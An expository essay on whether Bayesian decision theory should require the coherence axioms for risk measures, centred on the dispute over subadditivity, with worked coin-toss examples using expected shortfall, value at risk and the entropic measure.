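# Should Bayesian decision theory require coherent risk measures? The dispute over subadditivity

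## Risk measures, expected loss and two meanings of coherence

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain loss into a single number. Banks use risk measures to decide how much capital to hold against a portfolio, and regulators write them into their rules. Bayesian decision theory also assigns a number to an uncertain loss. A Bayesian calculates the expected loss of each available action, which is the average of the possible losses weighted by her own probabilities, and chooses the action with the smallest expected loss. In finance, *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties as desirable in a risk measure and called measures with all four "coherent". Whether a Bayesian's own numbers should have these four properties is disputed.

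In *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, the statisticians James Watson and Chris Holmes (2016) consider decisions based on a probability model that is wrong in some unknown way. They recommend looking at the whole distribution of losses that each action could bring, and they review several ways to summarise it, some of which come from finance. They note that expected loss and the cautious minimax rule are both coherent in the financial sense. But they write that the use of coherence in Bayesian decision theory "does not seem appropriate in general", because one of the four axioms, subadditivity, fails in many applications. Subadditivity requires that the risk of two positions held together never exceed the sum of their separate risks.

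They support the remark with a footnote giving what they call a trivial example. Gamble A loses £10 if a fair coin lands heads and gamble B loses £10 if it lands tails, so someone who takes both on the same toss loses £10 for certain. Both the remark and the footnote appear in the draft that Watson and Holmes (2015) circulated and in the published version. Neither version applies a risk measure to the gambles, so readers have to supply the definitions before judging what the example proves.

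### Loss, expected loss and minimax

A loss is a number that depends on the action taken and on the unknown state of the world, and a larger loss is worse. Watson and Holmes write it L_a(θ), where a is the action and θ is the unknown state. Many authors in finance work with gains instead, so their formulas have the opposite signs.

The decision maker starts with prior probabilities for the possible states. When data arrive, she multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of the data in that state, then rescales the products to add up to one. The results are her posterior probabilities. Suppose that a coin is either fair or two-headed, and that she gives the two-headed coin a prior probability of 0.1. If one toss comes up heads, the products are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the fair coin and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the two-headed coin, so the posterior probability of a two-headed coin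 is 0.1/0.55, about 0.18.

Now suppose that she must either accept a gamble in which she loses £10 if the next toss is heads, or pay £5.70 to avoid it. Before she saw any toss, her probability of heads was 0.55 and the expected loss of the gamble was £5.50, so she would have accepted it. After one head, her probability for the next toss rises to about 0.59 and the expected loss to £5.91, so she pays. She compares only the expected losses, so it makes no difference to her that one option is certain and the other is not. If she does mind the uncertainty, the standard way to include this is in the loss itself, by counting a £10 loss as more than ten times as bad as a £1 loss.

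The minimax rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950, does not use probabilities. A person who follows it chooses the action whose largest possible loss across all states is smallest. The largest possible loss is £10 for the gamble and £5.70 for the payment, so a minimax decision maker pays, whatever the coin has shown so far. Watson and Holmes object that the rule's user treats every situation with extreme pessimism, as though Nature waited for her choice and then picked the state that hurt her most.

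The word "risk" is confusing here because statisticians often use it to mean expected loss. In the standard terminology, which *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) follows, the "Bayes risk" of a decision rule is its expected loss averaged over the prior, with no extra weight on bad outcomes.

### The four axioms

Let X and Y be uncertain losses and ρ a risk measure. Artzner and his co-authors call ρ coherent if it obeys the following axioms. The axioms use the sign convention for losses, as in *Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems* (2026), an engineering paper that compares them with the axioms of decision theory.

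1. Monotonicity: if X ≤ Y in every state, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y). A loss that is never larger than another is never riskier.
2. Translation invariance: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for any constant c. An extra loss of £5 that is certain to occur raises the risk by exactly £5.
3. Positive homogeneity: ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for any positive number λ. Doubling the stake doubles the risk.
4. Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Holding two risks together is never riskier than the sum of holding each alone.

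Translation invariance allows a bank to read ρ(X) as a sum of money. If the bank sets aside ρ(X) in cash against the loss X, the remaining position is X − ρ(X), and by the axiom its risk is ρ(X) − ρ(X) = 0. Watson and Holmes explain subadditivity as the claim that investors decrease their risk by diversifying. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) write in *Expected Shortfall* that the risk of a portfolio should equal the sum of the risks of its parts only when the same events can set off all of the losses at once, and should be strictly smaller otherwise.

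Watson and Holmes state monotonicity in a slightly stronger form. They require ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) whenever, for every threshold, Y is at least as likely as X to exceed it, even if X is larger than Y in some states. Two gambles with the same odds and the same stakes must then have the same risk. So gambles A and B in the footnote must be equally risky, although they never lose on the same toss.

Expected loss obeys all four axioms, and it satisfies subadditivity with equality because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The largest possible loss, which minimax decision makers compare, also obeys them. No state can make X + Y larger than the worst value of X plus the worst value of Y, and the total stays below that sum if the two worst cases occur in different states. Watson and Holmes therefore question whether a breach of subadditivity should disqualify the other numbers that a Bayesian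 might want to compute. The equality for expected loss also assumes that the loss from holding both risks is the sum of the two separate losses. This is natural for losses in pounds, but much less so for health or reputation, or for money when the decision maker cares more about losing the last pound than the first.

Artzner and colleagues also found that scenario-based methods can produce every coherent measure. These methods calculate the expected loss under each probability distribution in a collection and keep the largest result. Any measure defined this way is coherent, and every coherent measure can be defined this way from some collection, setting aside some technical conditions for infinitely many states. A collection with one distribution gives expected loss, and the collection of all possible distributions gives the largest possible loss. A cautious but not wholly pessimistic person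 might use a measure between these extremes.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile of the loss. For a chosen tail probability q, VaR is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most q. Bank regulators wrote VaR into official rules in the 1990s. Acerbi and Tasche describe it as the answer to an odd question, namely what the minimum loss is in the worst cases. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst fraction q of cases. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2002) proved that ES is the same quantity as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the name that Watson and Holmes use.

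Gamble A is enough to show how the two measures differ. It loses £10 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is £5.

At a tail probability of 0.4, VaR is £10. A smaller amount, such as £9, is too low because the loss exceeds it with probability 0.5, which is more than 0.4. At a tail probability of 0.6, VaR is £0 because the loss exceeds zero with probability 0.5, which is less than 0.6. VaR drops from £10 to £0 at a tail probability of exactly 0.5.

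ES at 0.4 is also £10, since the worst 40 per cent of cases are all heads. At 0.6 the worst cases are the 50 per cent that are heads and another 10 per cent that are tails, which cost nothing, so ES is (0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 0)/0.6, or £8.33. ES stays at £10 up to q = 0.5 and then falls gradually to £5, the expected loss, at q = 1, where the "worst cases" are all the cases. As q shrinks towards zero, ES approaches the largest possible loss.

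The worst fraction of cases has to be exactly q, and with a lumpy gamble like this one it is easy to get that wrong. A tempting shortcut is to average all losses at or above VaR. At 0.6 that would mean averaging every outcome, since VaR is zero, and the answer would be £5. Acerbi and Tasche warn against the shortcut, which can even break subadditivity when single outcomes have positive probability. Their own formula corrects for the surplus cases. In terms of losses it is

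ES = (1/q) × [E(X; X ≥ VaR) − VaR × (P(X ≥ VaR) − q)],

where E(X; X ≥ VaR) is the part of the expected loss that comes from losses at or above VaR. For gamble A at 0.4 this gives (5 − 10 × 0.1)/0.4 = 10, as it should. The formula for CVaR in the 2015 draft by Watson and Holmes lacks the correction, because it presupposes a smooth distribution of losses. For the coin at 0.4 it would yield 5/0.4 = £12.50, more than anyone can lose.

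ES also depends on the size of the worst losses, while VaR often does not. If gamble A cost £10,000 on heads instead of £10, its VaR at 0.6 would still be zero, but its ES would rise to £8,333. The two standard complaints against VaR are this insensitivity to the size of losses and the fact that it can break subadditivity, so it is not coherent.

ES obeys all four axioms for any distribution of losses, and Acerbi and Tasche (2001) give a short argument for subadditivity. Suppose there are n equally likely scenarios and the worst fraction contains w of them. The sum of the combined loss X + Y over its w worst scenarios includes w values of X, which cannot add up to more than the w largest values of X. The same holds for Y. Dividing by w gives ES(X + Y) ≤ ES(X) + ES(Y).

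ES is also the largest expected loss obtainable by shifting probability towards the bad states, provided that no state's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q. At q = 0.6, the probability of heads can rise from 0.5 to 0.833, which again gives gamble A an expected loss of £8.33.

### Three things called coherence

In finance, coherence is a property of a risk measure, a single function that assigns numbers to losses. Such a function need not involve anyone's beliefs. For example, it can assign each position its largest possible loss.

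Bayesians had already used the word "coherence" in a different sense. For Bruno de Finetti, the founder of the subjective theory of probability, coherence is a property of a person's prices. She names a price P(X) for each uncertain loss X, and at that price she would take on the loss from someone else or pay someone else to take it from her, in any amount. If she takes on c₁ units of the loss X₁, c₂ units of X₂, and so on (a negative number means that she passes the loss on), her gain is the sum of the terms c_k × (P(X_k) − X_k). Her prices are coherent if no finite set of such trades makes her lose at least some fixed positive amount in every state.

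A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for a person whose degrees of belief are incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its negation also to degree 0.51. She is willing to pay $0.51 for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and $0.51 for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays $1.02 and gets back $1 whether or not the statement is true.

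De Finetti also defined coherence using penalties instead of trades. A person states a number for each uncertain quantity and receives a penalty that grows with her error, such as its square. She is incoherent if some other set of numbers would have given her a lower penalty in every state. The believer in the example would receive a penalty of 0.49² + 0.51² = 0.5002 whether the statement is true or false. If she had stated 0.5 both times, her penalty would have been 0.5000 in either case. *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* (2013) includes a proof that this definition remains equivalent to the first even for unbounded quantities.

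Either definition implies that coherent prices are linear. According to *Uncertainty measures* (2021), P(λX + μY) must equal λP(X) + μP(Y) for any numbers λ and μ, a positive quantity must have a positive price, and a certain 1 must have a price of 1. The price of two losses together therefore equals the sum of their separate prices, whereas the subadditivity axiom requires only that their combined risk not exceed the sum of their separate risks. The two fields still share some mathematics. The fundamental theorem of asset pricing links the absence of riskless profits in a market to the existence of suitable probabilities. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) treats this theorem and de Finetti's theorem as a single result, applied to prices in one case and to beliefs in the other.

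In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage based Bayesian coherence on preferences instead of prices. His axioms require, among other things, that a person can rank any two actions and that her rankings are transitive. They also include the sure-thing principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* explains as comparing two actions without regard to the states in which they have identical consequences. Savage derived both a person's probabilities and her utilities from these axioms. *On rereading Savage* (2021) identifies this as his advance over earlier theories, which took the probabilities as known. Utility is loss with the sign reversed, and *The Bayesian Way* (2025) sets out a closely related set of axioms under which minimising expected loss is the only remaining criterion for choosing. De Finetti's condition and Savage's are both called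 Bayesian coherence.

Coherence can also describe a rule for learning from data. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, update beliefs about a quantity such as a median without a full probability model of the data. They multiply the prior probability of each value θ by exp(−l(θ, x)), where l(θ, x) measures how badly θ fits the observation x, and rescale. They call an updating rule coherent if it gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or one after the other. Their rule has this property, update coherence, because losses add across observations and the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. Ordinary Bayesian updating is the special case in which l is minus the logarithm of the probability of the data given θ. With the doubtful coin, a second head raises the probability that the coin is two-headed from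 2/11 to 4/13, and learning of both heads at once also gives 4/13.

Watson and Holmes use "coherent" in all three senses in a single paper. They call minimising expected loss the rational coherent approach, citing Savage. They also call risk measures coherent in the sense of Artzner and colleagues, and warn in a footnote that this definition differs from the "Bayesian coherence" they discuss later. The later discussion concerns update coherence, and there they require the worst-case distribution in their own robust method to be the same however the data are divided into two parts.

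Update coherence does not imply Bayesian coherence either. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) prove that an update of the kind Bissiri and colleagues propose is ordinary Bayesian conditioning only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. In one of their examples, the loss for estimating the spread σ of a set of measurements y is the sum of y²/(2σ²). The update gives the same answer however the measurements are batched, but that answer is not a Bayesian posterior, because the loss lacks the term n log σ, for n measurements, that appears in the normal distribution's negative log-likelihood. McAlinn and Takanashi regard the answer as a rule for choosing at random among actions, which can also be coherent, though in a different sense from a belief.

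Once the two senses of coherence are distinguished, there are three positions on Watson and Holmes's remark. The first requires any number that guides a decision under uncertainty to satisfy the four axioms. The second agrees with Watson and Holmes that a Bayesian need not satisfy them. The third, a middle position, keeps the axioms for certain jobs, such as setting a bank's capital or checking a decision that someone has already reached by expected loss. The disagreement depends on whether a person who violates subadditivity exposes herself to a sure loss, whether real risks when combined ever exceed the sum of the separate risks, and whether someone who follows a risk measure other than expected loss can keep to her plans as information arrives.

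## The case against requiring the axioms

A Bayesian who follows Savage chooses by minimising expected loss. She doesn't need a separate risk measure, because her loss function already reflects any dislike of uncertainty. From her point of view, risk-measure coherence is an extra constraint on preferences that are already consistent, and anyone who wants to impose it has to justify it.

The axioms of expected-utility theory combine losses in a different way from subadditivity. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a version of the theory for known probabilities. *Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems* lists its four axioms, one of which is independence. If an agent prefers loss X to loss Y, independence requires her to prefer a lottery that gives X with probability p and a third loss Z otherwise to one that gives Y with probability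 p and Z otherwise. She suffers only one of the losses in either lottery, whereas subadditivity concerns suffering X and Y together. No axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage mentions adding losses. For an expected-utility maximiser, "take both bets" is one more action with its own expected loss, and the axioms leave open how it compares with taking each bet alone.

### Losses in pounds and losses in disutility

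Whether her numbers are coherent depends on the unit she uses to measure losses. In *Submodular Risk Measures*, Wang and Yu (2026) write the expected loss of an amount of money X as E[ℓ(X)], where ℓ is the loss function, and point out that ℓ(X) need not be in the same unit as X. X is in pounds, while ℓ(X) measures how much losing them hurts, which economists call disutility.

Suppose that losing x pounds gives her ℓ(x) = 10 × (exp(0.1x) − 1) points of disutility. Losing £1 then gives her 1.05 points, losing £10 gives her 17.18 and losing £20 gives her 63.89. She is risk averse, since losing the second £10 adds far more disutility than losing the first.

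If she measures everything in points, her expected loss is coherent, as Watson and Holmes observe. But this coherence does not apply to adding bets, because the points for a combined bet are not the sum of the points for its parts. Two losses of £10 come to 63.89 points if she scores them together, but 34.37 points if she scores them separately and adds the results.

Points also mean little on their own. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) makes the general remark that an expected utility has no meaning except in comparison with other expected utilities, whereas the certainty equivalent has units. The certainty equivalent is the sure loss that she finds exactly as bad as the uncertain one:

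c(X) = ℓ⁻¹(E[ℓ(X)]).

She averages the points and converts the average back into pounds. With her loss function, this gives the entropic risk measure, c(X) = (1/θ) log E[exp(θX)], where θ = 0.1 per pound is her degree of risk aversion.

She expects 8.59 points from the bet "lose £10 on heads", the same as from a sure loss of £6.20. She would therefore pay up to £6.20 to escape a bet whose expected loss is £5. The table shows what happens when she holds two such bets, whose separate certainty equivalents add up to £12.40.

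| Two £10 bets held together | Expected disutility (points) | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| One loses on heads, the other on tails, same toss | 17.18 | £10.00 |
| Each on its own separate toss | 24.56 | £12.40 |
| Both lose on heads, same toss | 31.95 | £14.34 |

The last row is the original bet with the stake doubled. It violates subadditivity, because £14.34 is more than £12.40, and positive homogeneity for the same reason. Subadditivity holds in the other two rows.

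Tsanakas and Desli (2003), in *Risk measures and theories of choice*, list a general property of the entropic measure, which actuaries call the exponential premium principle. Combining risks reduces their total measured risk when they tend to offset each other, leaves it unchanged when they are independent and increases it when they tend to occur together. Tsanakas and Desli report that the actuary Jan Dhaene and his co-authors defended the increase in 2003, arguing that adding positively related risks makes a portfolio riskier and should require more capital.

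A risk-averse person does obey a different rule about pairs of losses. Two positions X and Y can be rearranged into one that pays the worse of the two in every state and another that pays the better. The total in each state is unchanged, but the new positions vary less. Wang and Yu prove that the sum of the certainty equivalents never rises under this rearrangement exactly when the loss function is convex, meaning that each extra pound lost hurts at least as much as the one before. They call this property submodularity and describe it as a reward for flattening risks. For the bets on heads and on tails, the worse outcome is always a £10 loss and the better is always nothing, so the certainty equivalents add up to £10, compared with £12.40 for the original pair. With two copies of the same bet, the rearrangement changes nothing, so the total stays the same.

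### Why coherence in pounds means risk neutrality

The exponential loss function does not give coherent certainty equivalents, and neither does any other risk-averse loss function ℓ. The proof is short if ℓ is smooth.

Translation invariance requires c(X + m) = c(X) + m for every uncertain loss X and every fixed amount m. If she is indifferent between X and a sure loss s, she must therefore stay indifferent after losing a further m in either case. A sure loss beforehand never changes any of her rankings, so ℓ(x) and ℓ(x + m) describe the same preferences. Two loss functions can do that only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant:

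ℓ(x + m) = a × ℓ(x) + b,

where a and b may depend on m but not on x. Differentiating once gives ℓ′(x + m) = a × ℓ′(x), and differentiating again gives ℓ″(x + m) = a × ℓ″(x). Dividing removes a, so the ratio ℓ″/ℓ′ is the same at x + m as at x. This ratio is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion, the standard measure of how sharply the loss function bends, and it must now be a constant θ. The only functions with a constant ratio are the exponential ones, and the linear ones if θ = 0.

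Positive homogeneity then rules out the exponential functions. For a bet multiplied by λ,

(1/θ) log E[exp(θλX)] = λ × (1/(λθ)) log E[exp(λθX)].

The right-hand side is λ times the certainty equivalent of the original bet for someone with risk aversion λθ. Homogeneity would require the same expression with risk aversion θ. But a more risk-averse person will always pay more to escape an uncertain loss, so the two can be equal only if θ = 0. She is then risk neutral, and her certainty equivalent is the expected loss in pounds.

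Dropping homogeneity but keeping subadditivity does not help her. If θ is positive, the doubled bet violates subadditivity. If θ is negative, so that she likes risk, the pair of gambles in Watson and Holmes's footnote violates it, because each £10 gamble costs her less than its expected £5 but the two together cost £10 for certain. For expected-utility maximisers, translation invariance and subadditivity together imply risk neutrality.

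The certainty equivalent is translation invariant essentially only for linear or exponential utility, and positively homogeneous only for logarithmic or power utility, which includes the linear case. Bäuerle and Rieder (2017) state this result in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time*, in the form Alfred Müller gave it in a 2007 article on certainty equivalents as risk measures. Laeven and Stadje (2011), in *Entropy Coherent and Entropy Convex Measures of Risk*, trace versions of such results to the classic book on inequalities by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya and to textbooks by the actuaries Hans Gerber and Marc Goovaerts. Laeven and Stadje also extend the result on translation invariance to people who judge an action by its worst expected loss over several priors.

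The finance literature describes the same clash. *Coherent measurement of factor risks* notes that the plain expectation is the only expected utility that is also a coherent utility, because every other one breaks translation invariance. That result applies to utility measured in points. When utility is converted to pounds, the exponential function satisfies translation invariance but fails at the next step. *Risk measurement with equivalent utility principles* (2006) says that most risk measures in the financial mathematics literature of the time "disregard the utility concept", which amounts to assuming linear utility and limits where they can be applied.

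Tsanakas and Desli distinguish two readings of homogeneity. Artzner and colleagues justified the axiom as a change of units, since a bank's risk should not depend on whether it reports in pounds or pence. The entropic measure meets this requirement as long as θ is converted too. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) shows that if one new unit equals *a* old units, θ must be multiplied by *a*. A person with θ = 0.1 per pound has θ = 0.001 per penny, and her certainty equivalent for the bet of 1,000 pence is 620 pence.

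The other reading is that a bet twice as large is exactly twice as risky, and here the entropic measure disagrees. With θ fixed at 0.1 per pound, the price of a fair coin toss rises much faster than the stake:

| Loss on heads | Certainty equivalent | Per pound at stake |
|---|---|---|
| £1 | £0.51 | 0.51 |
| £10 | £6.20 | 0.62 |
| £20 | £14.34 | 0.72 |
| £100 | £93.07 | 0.93 |

She is nearly risk neutral about the £1 bet but treats the £100 bet almost as a certain loss. Any smooth loss function is nearly straight over a small enough range, so every expected-utility maximiser with such a function is nearly risk neutral about tiny stakes. Homogeneity would require them to be nearly risk neutral about stakes of any size.

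Insurance mathematics provides a reason for the rising price that does not depend on utility. Tsanakas and Desli describe an insurer with a starting reserve S who faces independent claims with the same distribution every year. If the insurer charges the entropic measure of the claims with parameter θ as its annual premium, its probability of ever running out of money is at most exp(−θS). Suppose the annual claim is £10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and the reserve is £50. A premium of £6.20 corresponds to θ = 0.1, so the probability of ruin is at most exp(−5), or 0.7 per cent. If the claim doubles and the premium doubles with it, as homogeneity implies, the new premium of £12.40 corresponds to θ = 0.05, and the bound rises to exp(−2.5), or 8.2 per cent. Doubling the reserve to £100 brings the bound back to 0.7 per cent. The homogeneous price is therefore adequate only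 if the reserve grows in proportion to the claims.

### Two ways around the theorem

The theorem needs translation invariance, an axiom many risk-averse people would reject for themselves. Suppose someone has £100 and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, a common choice that makes people less averse to a given bet as they grow richer. She faces a loss of £50 on heads. She values an even chance of £100 and £50 the same as a sure √(100 × 50) = £70.71, so her certainty equivalent is a loss of £29.29. If she must also lose £10 for certain, she has an even chance of £90 and £40, which she values the same as a sure £60, a loss of £40. The sure £10 loss has raised her certainty equivalent by £10.71 rather than £10, because she is now poorer and more averse to the bet. Her valuations are homogeneous in the sense of Müller's theorem only if her whole wealth doubles when the bet does. Logarithmic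 utility can't be used if amounts can be negative, as with a bank's profits and losses, and *Utility-based acceptability indices* (2023) reports that only linear utility then gives a certainty equivalent that scales with the bet.

The theorem does not apply to other ways of getting from utility to money, because they do not use the certainty equivalent. The economists Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle defined an *optimized* certainty equivalent, in which a person sets aside an amount η now and applies a disutility function ℓ only to the rest of the loss. If X is her loss, she chooses η to minimize η + E[ℓ(X − η)]. *Some Studies on Stochastic Optimization based Quantitative Risk Management* (2025) reports their finding that the resulting measure is coherent exactly when the utility function consists of two straight pieces. One such function, which counts each pound of loss beyond the reserve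 1/q times and any money left in the reserve as zero, gives expected shortfall. For gamble A at q = 0.6, the best reserve is zero and the result is 0.5 × 10/0.6 = £8.33, the same as before.

A disutility function can therefore lead to a coherent measure without risk neutrality. But the person chooses a new η for each position, so she does not rank positions by the expected value of one fixed function of her final wealth. Savage's axioms require such a ranking, so a follower of Savage cannot make her choices coherent in this way.

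### What expected-utility theory has to say about combining gambles

Expected-utility theorists have also asked how a reasonable person treats several gambles at once, and their answers look quite different from subadditivity. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson wrote that he had offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The package is attractive, with an expected gain of $5,000 and about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money.

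Samuelson proved that the two answers cannot both fit expected utility if the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the series. After 99 bets, he would refuse one more whatever the earlier results, so he prefers 99 bets to 100. The same argument shows that he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. Samuelson called his colleague's reasoning a fallacy of large numbers.

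Constant risk aversion always meets Samuelson's condition, because a person with constant θ treats a bet the same at any level of wealth. If θ is 0.005 per dollar, the single bet has a certainty equivalent of a $1.65 loss, so she refuses it. Certainty equivalents for independent risks add up under the entropic measure, so the hundred bets are equivalent to a certain loss of $165 and she refuses them too.

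Among smooth nonlinear utilities, only the exponential has this additivity. In *A note on additive risk measures in rank-dependent utility*, Goovaerts, Kaas and Laeven (2010) considered a wider theory in which people may also distort probabilities. They proved that the resulting measure is additive only if utility is linear or exponential and the person does not distort probabilities. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (2026) considers people whose preferences are never reversed by an independent background risk, and builds all their certainty equivalents from entropic ones.

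Constant risk aversion is a special case, so in 1987 the economists John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser asked what to require of utility functions in general. They called risk aversion "proper" if an agent who would refuse each of two independent gambles would still refuse one after being forced to take the other. Exponential, power and logarithmic utilities all satisfy this condition.

Subadditivity sets an upper limit on the risk of a pair of gambles, which may not exceed the sum of their separate risks. Pratt and Zeckhauser's condition, proper risk aversion, sets a lower limit for independent gambles, since two bad ones must not become a good one when combined. Expected shortfall satisfies the first condition but not the second. At a tail probability of 5 per cent, Samuelson's single bet has an expected shortfall of $100, because the worst 5 per cent of cases are all losses. The hundred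 bets have an expected shortfall of about −$1,900, because even their worst 5 per cent of cases bring an average gain of that amount. A person who accepts only positions with a negative risk therefore refuses the single bet and accepts the hundred, as Samuelson's colleague did.

This may not count against expected shortfall, despite Samuelson's word "fallacy." Many people would take the hundred bets, and a theory that forbids this may be wrong. Samuelson's proof also does not apply to anyone who would accept the single bet after winning a few thousand dollars. The literature does establish that a consistent person can have carefully worked-out views about combining gambles without adopting subadditivity.

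### Other axioms, other measures

Some theorists, including the economist Marzena Rostek in 2010, have started from different axioms of choice and reached a measure that breaks subadditivity. In Watson and Holmes's summary, her axioms describe a person by a single quantile, and the rational action is the one with the smallest value at risk (VaR) at that quantile. The minimax rule is the extreme case with a tail probability of zero. She defends such preferences as robust, since an error in modelling the far tail of the losses does not affect a quantile nearer the middle.

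At a tail probability of 0.6, gambles A and B each have a VaR of zero (section one shows the calculation for A), but together they have a VaR of £10. A person with Rostek's preferences who follows the 60 per cent rule is therefore content with either gamble alone but not with both together. Her risk measure violates subadditivity, even though her preferences satisfy a full set of axioms for choice.

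She will choose the same action whether she measures losses in pounds or in points. An increasing function such as ℓ changes the sizes of the losses but not their order, so applying ℓ to a quantile of the losses gives the same quantile of the disutilities. She does not need a utility function to express her attitude to risk, because her choice of quantile expresses it.

To do this, she must give up Savage's sure-thing principle. Suppose that three states are equally likely and that she minimises the median loss. Action f costs £0 in the first state and £10 in the second, while action g costs £4 in both. In the third state the two actions cost the same amount. If that amount is £0, the median loss is £0 for f and £4 for g, so she prefers f. If it is £20, the medians are £10 and £4, so she prefers g. A Besian who follows Savage cannot accept that her choice depends on the loss in a state where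 the two actions do not differ. Watson and Holmes themselves use VaR to inspect the distribution of losses, not to replace expected loss, and they note that a single quantile discards much of the information in the distribution. Rostek's result therefore supports the narrower point that subadditivity does not follow from the idea of rational choice as such.

The mathematicians Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied took a more moderate course in 2002. They kept monotonicity and translation invariance but replaced positive homogeneity and subadditivity with one weaker condition, convexity:

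ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y) for λ between 0 and 1.

Convexity means that the risk of a mixture of two positions is never greater than the same weighted average of their separate risks. Wang and Yu note that convexity and subadditivity are equivalent for measures that satisfy homogeneity, so the two conditions can differ only when risk does not grow in proportion to position size.

The entropic measure is convex for positive θ. Holding half of gamble A and half of gamble B loses £5 for certain, which is less than the £6.20 risk of either gamble alone, so the measure still rewards diversification. Convexity also permits the £14.34 risk of the doubled bet. A single bet is an equal mix of a doubled bet and no bet, so convexity requires only that £6.20 be at most half of £14.34, or £7.17. In general, a convex measure that assigns zero risk to an empty position assigns a doubled position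 at least twice the risk of the original. Föllmer and Schied wanted to allow more than twice the risk partly because a very large position can be hard to sell in an illiquid market.

Convex measures have a formula like the one for coherent measures, in which a person calculates the expected loss under several probability distributions and takes the largest. For a convex measure, she first subtracts a penalty from each expected loss, and the penalty is greater for less plausible distributions. For the entropic measure, the penalty is 1/θ times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. With gamble A and θ = 0.1, the largest result comes from raising the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.731. The expected loss is then £7.31, the penalty is £1.11, and the difference is £6.20. Laeven and Stadje use this formula to give θ a second meaning. A person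 may have a large θ because she dislikes risk, or because she distrusts the probabilities and wants to guard against errors in them, and the numbers are the same in both cases.

Convexity also fits expected utility better than coherence does, but this again depends on how she turns utility into money. According to Bäuerle and Rieder, whose result covers both positive and negative amounts, the certainty equivalent is convex only for linear or exponential utility. Tsanakas and Desli instead use the smallest compensation for which a person would take on the loss. This compensation is translation invariant for any utility function, since a further sure loss of £10 requires £10 more. It is also convex whenever the person is risk averse. With the same preferences, the woman with £100 and logarithmic utility would pay up to £29.29 to get rid of the £50 bet but would take it on for £28.08, and only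 the second number comes from a convex risk measure.

The entropic measure has another advantage for a Bayesian: it is essentially the only risk measure that depends only on the distribution of losses and remains consistent as information arrives, as Kupper and Schachermayer (2009) proved in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*.

### Which utility function is reasonable?

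Defenders of the four axioms can point out that the theorems on consistent preference establish only that a consistent person has some utility function. That function can be any increasing one, including an absurd one.

For example, the person with θ = 0.1 per pound would refuse an even chance of losing £10 or winning a million pounds. She accepts a bet only if E[exp(θX)] is at most 1, and the possible £10 loss alone contributes 0.5 × exp(1), or about 1.36, so she would refuse however large the prize. Her preferences satisfy every axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, yet few people would call her refusal sensible.

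A more plausible θ for a person of ordinary means might be 0.0001 per pound. Subadditivity still fails, but the failure is only sizeable at larger stakes. The doubled £10 bet now costs only a quarter of a penny more than twice the price of the single bet. For a £10,000 bet the earlier proportions return, with £6,201 for the single bet and £14,338 for the doubled one, against £12,402 for twice the single price. So a moderately risk-averse Bayesian has nearly coherent certainty equivalents when stakes are small, but only because she is then nearly risk neutral. The conflict is substantial when stakes are large compared with 1/θ.

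Tsanakas and Desli make a related complaint about the exponential premium. For small portfolios it almost equals the expected loss, which leaves an insurer with almost no safety margin. They also consider its extra charge for positively related risks too strict for small portfolios. But they do not endorse coherent measures, because those ignore the strain of very large losses. They propose a measure that behaves almost coherently for small portfolios and more like the exponential premium for large ones.

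Supporters of the axioms can also reply that the theorem proves only that expected utility, risk aversion and a coherent certainty equivalent cannot all hold together, which leaves open which of them to give up. The economist Menahem Yaari gave up expected utility in 1987. He objected that it uses a single function to describe both how much a person values extra wealth and how much she fears risk, which he thought were separate matters (Laeven and Stadje, 2026, *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*). In his theory, utility is linear in money and a risk-averse person overstates the probability of bad outcomes. The resulting risk measures, including expected shortfall, are coherent. *Decision-making under risk* (Ruscitti, Dubey and Laguzzi, 2023) likewise states axioms of choice under which maximising utility is the same as minimising a coherent measure, the worst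 expected loss over several priors.

Yaari had firms in mind as much as people, and his main example of linear preferences was a company that maximises profit. The case for linear preferences is weaker for individuals. Coherent and convex measures rely on linearity in wealth, while expected utility relies on linearity in probabilities. Laeven and Stadje consider neither assumption a fully adequate description of how individuals choose.

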